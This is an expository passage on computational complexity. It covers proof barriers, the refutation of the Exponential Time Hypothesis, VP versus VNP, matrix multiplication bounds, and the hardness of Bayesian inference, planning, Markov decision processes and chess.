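The best-known such proof shows that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify by questioning an untrusted prover. Every problem a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE, and therefore in IP. But Fortnow describes an oracle, constructed in 2026 by Adam Bouland and colleagues, that lets a quantum computer quickly solve a problem outside IP.

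The proof of IP = PSPACE turns formulas into polynomials. NOT x becomes 1 − x and x AND y becomes xy, which give the right values when x and y are 0 or 1. The checker also evaluates the polynomial at other numbers, where a false claim is much more likely to be detected. An oracle has no formula to convert, so this method seems at first to avoid the relativization barrier.

In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method also has a barrier, which they called algebrization. They extended oracles to polynomials of low degree. For example, the polynomial x + y − 2xy extends an oracle that returns 1 exactly when its two input bits differ. It gives the same answers on bits, and it also gives −7 for x = 2 and y = 3. The proof of IP = PSPACE works again with access to such an extension. But some extended oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, so diagonalization and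 this conversion into polynomials are not enough to settle whether P equals NP, even together.

The remaining barrier, natural proofs, concerns circuits. Every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits, so one could prove P ≠ NP by showing that some NP problem has none. The usual plan is to find a property that the NP problem has but no function with small circuits has. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich called such a proof natural if most functions have the property and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table of values.

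Such a test would break much of cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit and a short secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. A function of 20 bits has a table of about a million entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables, of which 256-bit keys can produce at most 2^256. The function is secure only if nobody can tell these tables from random ones, and a natural proof would provide a test that does. Pseudorandom functions of the necessary strength exist if there are strong enough one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. So if cryptography is as secure as most theorists believe, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs more than polynomial-size circuits.

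Diagonalization avoids this barrier because it constructs one unusual function and doesn't rely on a property that most functions share. But it is still subject to the relativization barrier unless it is combined with a technique that doesn't relativize.

Ryan Williams found one such combination around 2010 and used it to prove that NEXP contains problems without polynomial-size circuits of a restricted type. These circuits have a fixed number of layers and may include gates that count modulo a fixed number. If small circuits of this type could solve everything in NEXP, then every satisfiable instance of Succinct 3-SAT would have an exponentially long solution that a small circuit could describe. A machine could guess that circuit and check it in fewer than 2^n steps, using a satisfiability algorithm slightly faster than brute force. This contradicts the fact that Succinct 3-SAT needs about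 2^n steps even on a machine that can guess.

The proof avoids all three barriers, and it shows that a better algorithm can lead to a lower bound. The circuit bound for E^NP obtained from the faster 3-SAT algorithm in October 2026 relies on such a connection.

### Time, memory and randomness

In 2025 Williams proved that any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine with several tapes can be repeated using only about √(t log t) memory, though this takes far more time. The previous best figure, from the 1970s, was about t/log t. Ignoring constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps needs about six million memory cells by the new method, compared with 25 billion by the old one.

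Williams divides the computation into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on a few earlier ones, which gives a tree of dependencies at most t/b levels deep, with about b bits at each node. Storing one node per level would take about t bits. James Cook and Ian Mertz had found a way to use the same memory at every level, by adding new values to its existing contents and subtracting them later. Their method needs only about log b extra bits per level. The total is roughly b + (t/b) log b bits, and choosing b near √(t log t) minimizes it.

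Machines can also solve more problems when they have substantially more memory. Combined with Williams's simulation, this implies that some problems solvable with memory s take nearly s² steps. Proving P ≠ PSPACE this way would require reducing the simulation's memory from about t^(1/2) to t^ε for every ε above zero. Every polynomial-time program could then run in memory n, while some problems in PSPACE need more. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's catalogue of OpenAI's October papers, lists a simulation with memory t^(2/5) for machines with a single tape. But moving an ordinary program to a single tape can square its running time, so for ordinary programs this gives only t^(4/5), which is weaker than Williams's result.

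The same collection contains a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, enough to store a few positions in the input. BPL also allows coin flips and a small probability of error. For example, a program can test whether two points in a network are connected by starting at one and following random links for long enough. It only has to store its current position and a count of its steps. Omer Reingold found a method for this problem that doesn't use randomness in the 2000s, and the new theorem covers every problem in BPL.

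Aaronson calls L = BPL one of the great conjectures about removing randomness, but adds that its truth was "never in serious doubt". OpenAI first released the proof without a version for the proof checker Lean, and according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) it soon added one. Every problem in BPL was already known to be in P, so the theorem has no direct bearing on whether P equals NP or PSPACE.

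### The permanent and the determinant

The closest result to P ≠ NP so far is VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two functions of a square matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, each function combines n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the rest.

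A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but we can compute its determinant in a few thousand steps. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so we can turn the entries below the diagonal into zeros and multiply the diagonal entries. This method fails for the permanent. If all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are 1, its permanent is 2, but subtracting the top row from the bottom row changes the permanent to 0.

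If a matrix of 0s and 1s records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent of such a matrix is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

VP is the class of polynomial families, with one polynomial for each size, whose degree and algebraic circuit size grow at most polynomially. Summing a VP family over all 0-or-1 settings of some of its variables gives a family in VNP. This resembles NP, except that a VNP polynomial adds up a value for each of exponentially many candidates, while an NP problem is to decide whether any candidate works. The permanent is complete for VNP over the ordinary numbers, so VP ≠ VNP there means that the permanent has no polynomial-size algebraic circuits.

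Anthropic proved this on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI published its own proof a few hours later. Anthropic's lower bound is exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates, where Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n raised to a constant times the cube root of log n. This exponent eventually exceeds any fixed number, but it grows very slowly. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, it would be 2.2 for n = 1,000, 2.7 for n = 1,000,000, and 10 only for n = 2^1000. The best known circuits have about 2^n gates, so the number of gates needed could be much larger than the bound.

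According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof adapts Volker Strassen's theory for comparing tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. This leads to two cases, and the proof handles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization. Aaronson expects that both proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier through diagonalization, but he doesn't yet know how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization.

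The theorem does not imply P ≠ NP. Nor does it imply its own closest Boolean counterpart, that Boolean circuits with polynomial size and about (log n)² layers cannot count the solutions to NP problems. According to *Computational Complexity*, this counterpart is itself weaker than the statement that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits. A Boolean circuit given the same numbers as an algebraic circuit can also compare them and work with their individual digits.

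Testing for zero illustrates the difference. We can test whether an algebraic circuit in VP computes the zero polynomial by evaluating it at random points. A nonzero polynomial of degree 100 gives zero at most 1% of the time if we choose each variable at random from 10,000 values. But a Boolean formula with 100 variables may be true for only one of 2^100 assignments, so random trials would almost certainly miss it. Deciding whether any assignment makes a Boolean formula true is NP-complete.

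Zhou (2026) builds on these methods in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, deriving VP ≠ VNP over every field by a geometric route. Zhou also shows that Boolean circuits for certain encodings of the satisfiability problem need more than linear size. Proving P ≠ NP this way would require a lower bound that exceeds every polynomial.

### Is a proof near?

Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. Aaronson lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in 2026, and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP the same year. These estimates are personal judgements.

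Aaronson's view of how soon a proof might come changed much more. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) described in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The day before, OpenAI had proved that multiplying n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and found, up to a small factor, how many linear gates a Fourier transform needs. The faster algorithms surprised Aaronson less than the proofs that nothing faster exists. He had never expected a lower bound above n² for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

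Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, whether by humans or machines. In a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow argues that our only general way to analyse polynomial-time algorithms is to simulate them, and relativization shows that simulation is not enough. Work on circuits, on the lengths of logical proofs and on algebraic geometry has stalled well before reaching the full power of polynomial time. Fortnow repeated the forecast on the blog on 3 December, after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen try to reach the moon.

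A proof must rule out infinitely many algorithms, but that part of this argument can't be decisive. As a commenter on the June post objected, Turing's short proof for the halting problem also ruled out infinitely many algorithms. The time hierarchy theorem does the same for EXP. The barriers are a better reason for doubt because they show that specific methods fail on P versus NP, but they don't show how long it will take to find a method that works. A commenter on the December post argued that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that few people would confidently predict what mathematicians could not prove in several centuries.

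Recent forecasts based on slow progress have done badly. In a paper from November 2026, Chukhin and colleagues still gave t log t as the best known lower bound on general algebraic circuits for any explicit polynomial with t variables and moderate degree. Before the month ended, the lower bound for the permanent exceeded every polynomial. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's proofs. The blog Computational Complexity now acknowledges not foreseeing that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. The June post also cited the difficulty of formalising even trivial facts about complexity classes in Lean, but OpenAI's formal proof of L = BPL has weakened that point.

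Still, algebraic circuits were always expected to be the easier case, and nobody has published a plan for extending the new methods to Boolean computation. The June post suggests two simpler goals: proving that no algorithm solves satisfiability in quadratic time, and proving that deterministic programs running in less than exponential time can replace randomised polynomial-time ones. The first proof would probably be stronger evidence that P ≠ NP is within reach than VP ≠ VNP is, because it would apply to ordinary programs.

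## Does NP-hard mean that the best algorithm takes exponential time?

No. If P ≠ NP, then no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2^√n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n but grows more slowly than 2^n. At n = 400, 2^√n is about a million steps, which take a millisecond at a billion steps a second, while 2^n is about 10^120 steps.

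It is easy to build an NP-complete problem that can be solved in less than exponential time. For example, 3-SAT can be changed so that each formula of length n must be followed by enough blanks to make an input of length N = n². Adding the blanks takes polynomial time, so the padded problem is still NP-complete, but exhaustive search now takes only about 2^√N steps. The same is true of some natural problems. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once is NP-complete even if the network can be drawn without crossing links, but algorithms can solve this case in 2^O(√n) steps for n points.

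Every EXP-hard problem takes close to exponential time in the worst case, at least 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c above zero. This is because the program F in the diagonal argument solves a problem that needs about 2^n steps, and a reduction makes an input at most polynomially longer. Nobody has proved a similar bound for NP-hard problems in general, so theorists relied on a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

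### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with n variables takes about 2^n steps. A clause with three variables excludes one of their eight possible settings, so a faster algorithm can pick a clause, try the other seven settings and repeat on what remains. This takes about 7^(n/3), or 1.91^n, steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about 1.62^n steps. By 2026 the best deterministic bound was about 1.33^n. Ignoring smaller factors, that means 35 minutes for 100 variables and 137 million years for 200. Each improvement lowered the base but left the exponent proportional to n.

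In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. Under this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the base of the exponential running time cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but the converse does not hold.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about k-SAT, in which clauses have at most k literals. It states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which k-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If this is true, exhaustive search would become nearly optimal as clauses get longer. Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture*, called SETH a cornerstone of contemporary algorithm design.

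These hypotheses are useful because reductions extend their lower bounds to other problems. For example, the translation of 3-SAT into clique turns m clauses into at most 3m points, and the sparsification lemma lets us assume that m is at most a constant times n, the number of variables. If an algorithm could find the largest clique among N points in 2^o(N) steps, where o(N) is any quantity that grows more slowly than N, we could use it to solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, contradicting ETH.

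*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the literature contains hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds based on ETH. Some closely matched the best known algorithms. For round trips in networks without crossing links, for example, ETH ruled out algorithms that take 2^o(√n) steps. SETH also gave lower bounds for problems in P. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used it to argue that it takes nearly n² steps to compute the edit distance between two strings, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other.

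### How the refutations work

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH, and Anthropic published its own the next day. Both algorithms are deterministic, and both count the solutions of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k, in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below εn for every ε > 0. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. An internal OpenAI model independently found the other algorithm. Both companies also produced Lean proofs. OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)² in place of log log n, which is still enough to refute ETH (Popular AI, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, 2026).

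Counting solutions seems harder than deciding whether one exists, but if a formula splits into two parts with no variables in common, we can count the solutions of each part and multiply. If each part has 50 of the formula's 100 variables, this means trying about 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not split like this, because their clauses link the variables too densely.

OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by changing the formula gradually. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the version in the main part of OpenAI's paper with a small example, the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z). Each clause scores 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two scores for each assignment and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives the number of solutions, which is 5.

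We now replace y in the second clause by the blend (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is an adjustable number, and write the score of a ∨ b as a + b − ab. The total becomes 5 − 2T, which is the original count at T = 0. At T = 1 the second clause is "z or z", which shares no variables with the first, so the formula splits and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so we can follow the line back to T = 0 and recover the 5 without counting the unsplit formula.

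For a larger formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree in T. The algorithm evaluates the polynomial and its rates of change at several values of T where the formula nearly splits into separate groups of variables, then uses the results to reconstruct the value at T = 0. No single value of T removes every link between groups, so the algorithm also records a few summaries of each group, such as how many of its variables are true, and goes through every combination of them. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change, which take a lot of computation. OpenAI's construction balances these amounts of computation so that all of them stay well below 2^n for large n. An appendix to its paper reaches the slightly better bound above by combining tables of numbers along a network.

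Anthropic's algorithm shows more directly where the √log n comes from. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm divides a formula among many nodes that must agree on the variables they share. It arranges the nodes in a square grid and rewrites the conditions for agreement as a sum of positive and negative terms. In each term, either the nodes in each row or the nodes in each column can be merged with little computation. Merging leaves a smaller problem of the same kind, on which the algorithm repeats the process.

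Each level of this process multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2 but squares the number of nodes needed. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raises the number of nodes needed to the fourth power and quadruples its logarithm. So the saving grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of nodes.

### Why 3-SAT is no faster in practice

The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, but its refutation doesn't make any real formula easier to solve. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then log log n / √log n is about 0.97 for a formula with a million variables, and the new bound is roughly 2^970,000 steps. The older bound of 1.33^n is about 2^409,000 steps.

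For n = 10^100 the factor is about 0.46, which is still worse than the older algorithm's 0.41. The new bound becomes better only at about 10^142 variables. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a formula down.

The actual constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithms stop trying every assignment. The algorithm in the appendix tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with about 39,500 decimal digits. For the algorithm in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. Passing these thresholds does not guarantee a speedup. For formulas with at most a fixed number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima find that the appendix's proof does not guarantee a running time better than 2^n until the number of variables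 and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

Majdoddin estimates that the published version of Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier algorithms at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2^(8.6 × 10^9). For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold is much lower but still about 2^420 clauses.

Better constants alone would not make the method practical. Majdoddin shows that no algorithm using the same kind of grid can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, counting only the largest term in the running time. Dias and Lima prove that the simplest form of OpenAI's method takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c > 0, on typical random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. It even takes more than polynomial time on a simple chain of clauses whose solutions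 can be counted in linear time. OpenAI's sharper versions avoid these limits, and a different method might too.

Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one also reduces to counting 3-SAT solutions, so the new algorithms apply to it. But *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) concludes that these algorithms have probably not made it significantly harder for quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones.

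### What happens to the lower bounds?

Every lower bound that assumed ETH or SETH has lost its premise, and some of those bounds are false. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the new algorithms also lead to subexponential ones for finding a small set of points that touches every link of a network and a large set of points with no links between them.

The new algorithms do not obviously help when the chosen points must also form a connected network. The natural way to express this condition in 3-SAT uses about n log n variables for n points. This makes the new exponent roughly n√(log n) × log log n, which is larger than n. For such problems, a lower bound based on ETH might still be true, but ETH is no longer a reason to believe it.

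Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L, with clauses of any size, in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0.

Brunner and colleagues prove that many ETH-based bounds still hold under this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. For round trips in networks without crossing links, it rules out algorithms that take 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)) steps for every ε > 0, whereas ETH rules out 2^o(√n). It cannot support bounds that depend on logarithmic factors in the exponent, such as the difference between 2^n and 2^(n log n). Like ETH, it is unproven, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree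 about whether an equivalent form of it is reasonable.

Many of the bounds for problems in P can rest instead on a conjecture about the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Given two lists of n strings of bits, the problem is to decide whether some string from one list and some string from the other have no 1 in the same position. The conjecture, which SETH implied, is that this takes nearly n² steps when the strings are a large enough constant times log n bits long. It remains open because the new algorithms are not known to solve the problem faster, as Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. For somewhat longer strings, Chukhin proves that circuits with any fixed number of layers need nearly n² gates. This bound assumes no hypothesis, but it does not apply to circuits in general.

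NP-completeness is unaffected, because a reduction relates two problems whether or not either one is hard. The proofs that P ≠ EXP and that Succinct Circuit Value has no polynomial-time algorithm do not use ETH. The new algorithms also do not settle P versus NP, since their running time exceeds every polynomial.

### 3SUM, shortest paths and matrix multiplication

Two well-known conjectures about problems in P were also disproved in October 2026. In 3SUM, we have n numbers and want to know whether three of them add up to zero. We can sort the list, then take each number in turn and look for the other two by moving inwards from both ends, which takes about n² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, we want the distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook algorithms take about n³ steps. Theorists had conjectured that no algorithm could reduce either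 exponent.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, and they simplified and extended it. Earlier researchers had reduced both problems to finding which links of a sparse network belong to triangles, as evidence that finding these triangles was hard. The new algorithm finds them faster in networks where one group of points is much smaller than the other two. It uses a fast method for multiplying matrices but skips the operations that affect only unwanted entries. The old reductions extend the improvement to many problems, including comparing RNA structures.

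The gain is again tiny in practice. For a billion numbers, n² is less than 2% larger than n^1.9992. Even if the constants were equal, the lower exponent would halve the number of steps only at about 10^376 numbers. Chukhin mentions that later papers have found faster algorithms for 3SUM.

Many theorists had been too optimistic about matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the exponent to about 2.81. Later work lowered it to 2.371339, which *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives as the record before OpenAI's results. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and Aaronson recalls colleagues being extremely confident that it was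 exactly 2.

OpenAI showed in October that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4, and in November that it is exactly 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof of the upper bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) constructs the algorithms explicitly, which OpenAI's October proof did not do. Like Strassen's algorithm, its scheme applies one fixed identity to smaller and smaller blocks.

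For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is a billion and n² is a hundred million, so the hoped-for exponent of 2 would have cut the number of operations tenfold if the constants were the same. But software has mostly used the schoolbook method, and sometimes Strassen's, because the constants in methods with still lower exponents have been too large for the matrices people actually multiply.

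## Which tasks of an intelligent system are hard in this sense?

Theorists have classified the complexity of formal versions of drawing conclusions from evidence, choosing actions and playing against an opponent. Exact inference is NP-hard. Some forms of planning and play are EXP-complete, so they have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. In most of these problems, as in Succinct Circuit Value, a short input describes something exponentially large, such as a probability distribution or a map of possible situations.

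### Inference in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a compact description of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. A table at each node gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of a complete situation, which assigns a value to every variable. Listing the probability of every situation for 50 yes-or-no variables would take about 10^15 numbers, but the tables need at most 200 if no variable has more than two parents.

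The inference problem is to compute the probability of one variable, given the observed values of some others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard. As Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the reason is that a network can encode a satisfiability problem. Take the 3-SAT formula used earlier,

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z).

Let x, y and z be fair coins without parents. Each clause has a node whose parents are the three coins, and the node is true with probability 1 if the coins satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. A last node, "all clauses true", has the three clause nodes as its parents. Each clause excludes one of the eight outcomes: all three coins false, only z false, and only y false. Five outcomes remain, so the probability of "all clauses true" is 5/8.

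With n variables, this probability is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so even deciding whether it is zero is as hard as 3-SAT. A node with m parents has a table of 2^m rows, so for long formulas the construction keeps the network small by combining the clause nodes through a chain of AND nodes with two parents each.

Updating on evidence is just as hard. Suppose we learn that all the clauses are true and want to know the new probability of x. We go through the five solutions and find that x is true in two of them, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 2/5.

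The class for such counting problems is #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which Leslie Valiant defined in 1979. A #P problem is to count the proofs an NP checker would accept, while the corresponding NP problem is only to decide whether there are any. Counting is probably much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time program that could call a #P solver could decide any statement with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for all". NP covers only the statements that begin with "there is" and never alternate.

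Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. A formula without negations, such as (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z), is true when every variable is true. But Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable in general, even when the clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times. Roth also reduced several other methods of reasoning under uncertainty to the same counting problem, so switching to them from Bayesian networks would not avoid the difficulty.

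The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 count solutions, so they also compute the probability that all clauses are true in less than exponential time. They don't help with any network that anyone could build, for the same reason that they don't help with real formulas.

### Planning

STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, describes the world by a list of conditions that are true or false, such as "the door is open". An operator has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of operators leads from a given initial state to the goals.

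With n conditions there are up to 2^n states. If the input listed every state and every step between them, planning would be the same as finding a route on a map, which is in P. A STRIPS description can be exponentially shorter than that list, and the shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the description.

One example is a binary counter, in which each condition is a binary digit, with 1 for true. Each digit has one operator, which the planner can use only if that digit is 0 and all lower digits are 1. The operator changes the digit to 1 and the lower digits to 0, which adds one to the number. With three digits, the state goes from 000 through 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 and 110 to 111. Only one operator is usable at each point, so no plan is shorter than these seven steps. With 50 conditions and 50 operators, the only plan has 2^50 − 1 steps and would take about 36 million years at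 one step a second.

A plan of that length is not a short proof of "yes", so the problem is not obviously in NP. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that it is PSPACE-complete. The proof that it is in PSPACE uses a method that repeatedly halves the plan. To check whether N steps can lead from one state to another, a program tries every state as a possible midpoint and runs the same check on each half with N/2 steps. For 50 conditions, this needs about 50 levels with a few 50-bit states stored at each, or several thousand bits in all. The method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time, since it may make around 2^2550 checks when there are only 2^50 states.

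For the other direction, Bylander translated Turing machines with polynomial memory into planning problems. One set of conditions records the symbol in each memory cell, and another records the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. Each of the machine's rules becomes one operator per cell, so the number of operators is polynomial. A plan that reaches the answer "yes" exists exactly when the machine gives that answer.

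This only works if operators can make conditions false. If they can only make conditions true, no plan needs to use an operator twice, so plans are short and the problem is in NP. The problem is still NP-complete, because making a condition true can block an operator that needs it to be false.

Planning is PSPACE-complete even if each operator has at most two preconditions and one postcondition. With one of each it is NP-hard, and nobody knows whether it is in NP, according to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*. They used a satisfiability solver to find how long the shortest plan can be with such operators. For problems with five conditions the maximum is 29 steps, close to the 31 needed to visit every state. With six it is only 39 out of 63, and with seven the longest they found was 50 out of 127. If the maximum keeps growing this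 slowly, the shortest plans always have polynomial length and the problem is in NP, but six or seven conditions are too few to say much about the trend.

### Acting under uncertainty

STRIPS operators always have the same effect. In a Markov decision process, an action can lead to any of several states, each with a known probability, and the aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes success likely enough. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives the example of building a sandcastle. An attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to keep out the waves and 1/4 if there isn't, and digging a moat works half the time.

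If there is time for two actions, digging first succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. Building at once, and trying again after a failure, is better, with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16. The same method of working backwards from the last action applies to any number of steps. Each step takes time polynomial in the number of states, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time if the input lists the states one by one.

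The problem becomes much harder if the controller cannot see the whole state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding an optimal policy over a limited number of steps is then PSPACE-complete. To see why hidden state makes the problem harder, suppose that chance secretly picks one clause of a formula, and the controller then sets the variables one at a time, succeeding if that clause is true. A controller that knew the clause would only have to make one of its literals true. One that doesn't know it must satisfy every clause to be certain of success. In the three-clause formula above, setting only z to false succeeds with probability 2/3, while setting y to true and x to false always succeeds.

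So far this is 3-SAT, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that control without observations is NP-complete. If chance sets every second variable and the controller sees each result as it comes, the controller can be certain of success only if it has a good reply to every possible sequence of random values. This is the game that defines quantified Boolean formulas. A state still only has to record the hidden clause, the current variable and whether the clause is true yet, so 100 clauses and 100 variables need about 20,000 states. The input can list all of them, so the hardness comes from hidden information.

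Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that a controller most likely cannot follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory while it runs, even if its designers have unlimited time to prepare it. Training a neural network is a form of preparation, so the result also applies to trained controllers, but it concerns only optimal behaviour in the worst case.

Large worlds usually come with a compact description instead of a list of states. The description can be a simulator, a small program that takes a state and an action and produces the next state with the right probabilities. With 100 true-or-false conditions, it covers 2^100 states. Littman (1997) proved in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* that, for worlds described this way, deciding whether a good enough policy exists is EXP-complete, even if the controller sees the full state.

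We can see why by turning an instance of Succinct Circuit Value into such a world. The states are the gates of the exponentially large circuit, and the controller starts at the output gate. At an OR gate, it chooses which input to move to, and at an AND gate, it moves to one of the inputs at random. The constant 1 is the goal and the constant 0 is a dead end. If there are no NOT gates, the controller can reach the goal with certainty exactly when the circuit outputs 1, because an OR gate needs only one input that is 1 and an AND gate needs both.

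NOT gates require one more bit of state, which flips whenever the controller passes through one. While the bit is set, OR swaps roles with AND, and 0 with 1. The small circuit that describes the large one serves as the simulator. A polynomial-time algorithm for control would therefore solve Succinct Circuit Value in polynomial time, which is impossible. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) likewise proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute an optimal policy when the process is described very succinctly.

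### Games

If an opponent rather than chance decides what happens at the AND gates, the same world becomes a two-player game. Chess has this structure because White needs only one good move in each position, but that move has to work against every reply.

The formal problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given chess position on an n × n board, with more pieces on larger boards. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this is EXP-complete. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (Zhang, 2022) describes their proof, which starts from a game about formulas. Each variable is true or false and belongs to one of the two players, who take turns flipping one of their own variables. Each player also has a formula and loses if it is true after their own move. Players can flip variables back and forth, so the game can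 last for exponentially many moves.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built chess positions that imitate this game. Each variable has its own block of pieces, and the players flip the variable by moving rooks in that block. When Black has made the losing formula true, White's queens can leave these blocks through exits that match the variables' values. One of the queens can then pass through the part of the board that represents a true clause and give checkmate. White can force a win in the chess position exactly when the first player can force a win in the formula game.

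To show that chess is in EXP, we can list all the positions and mark those in which White has already won. We then keep marking positions from which White can move to a marked one, or from which Black cannot avoid moving to one. This takes time polynomial in the number of positions, which is exponential in the size of the board.

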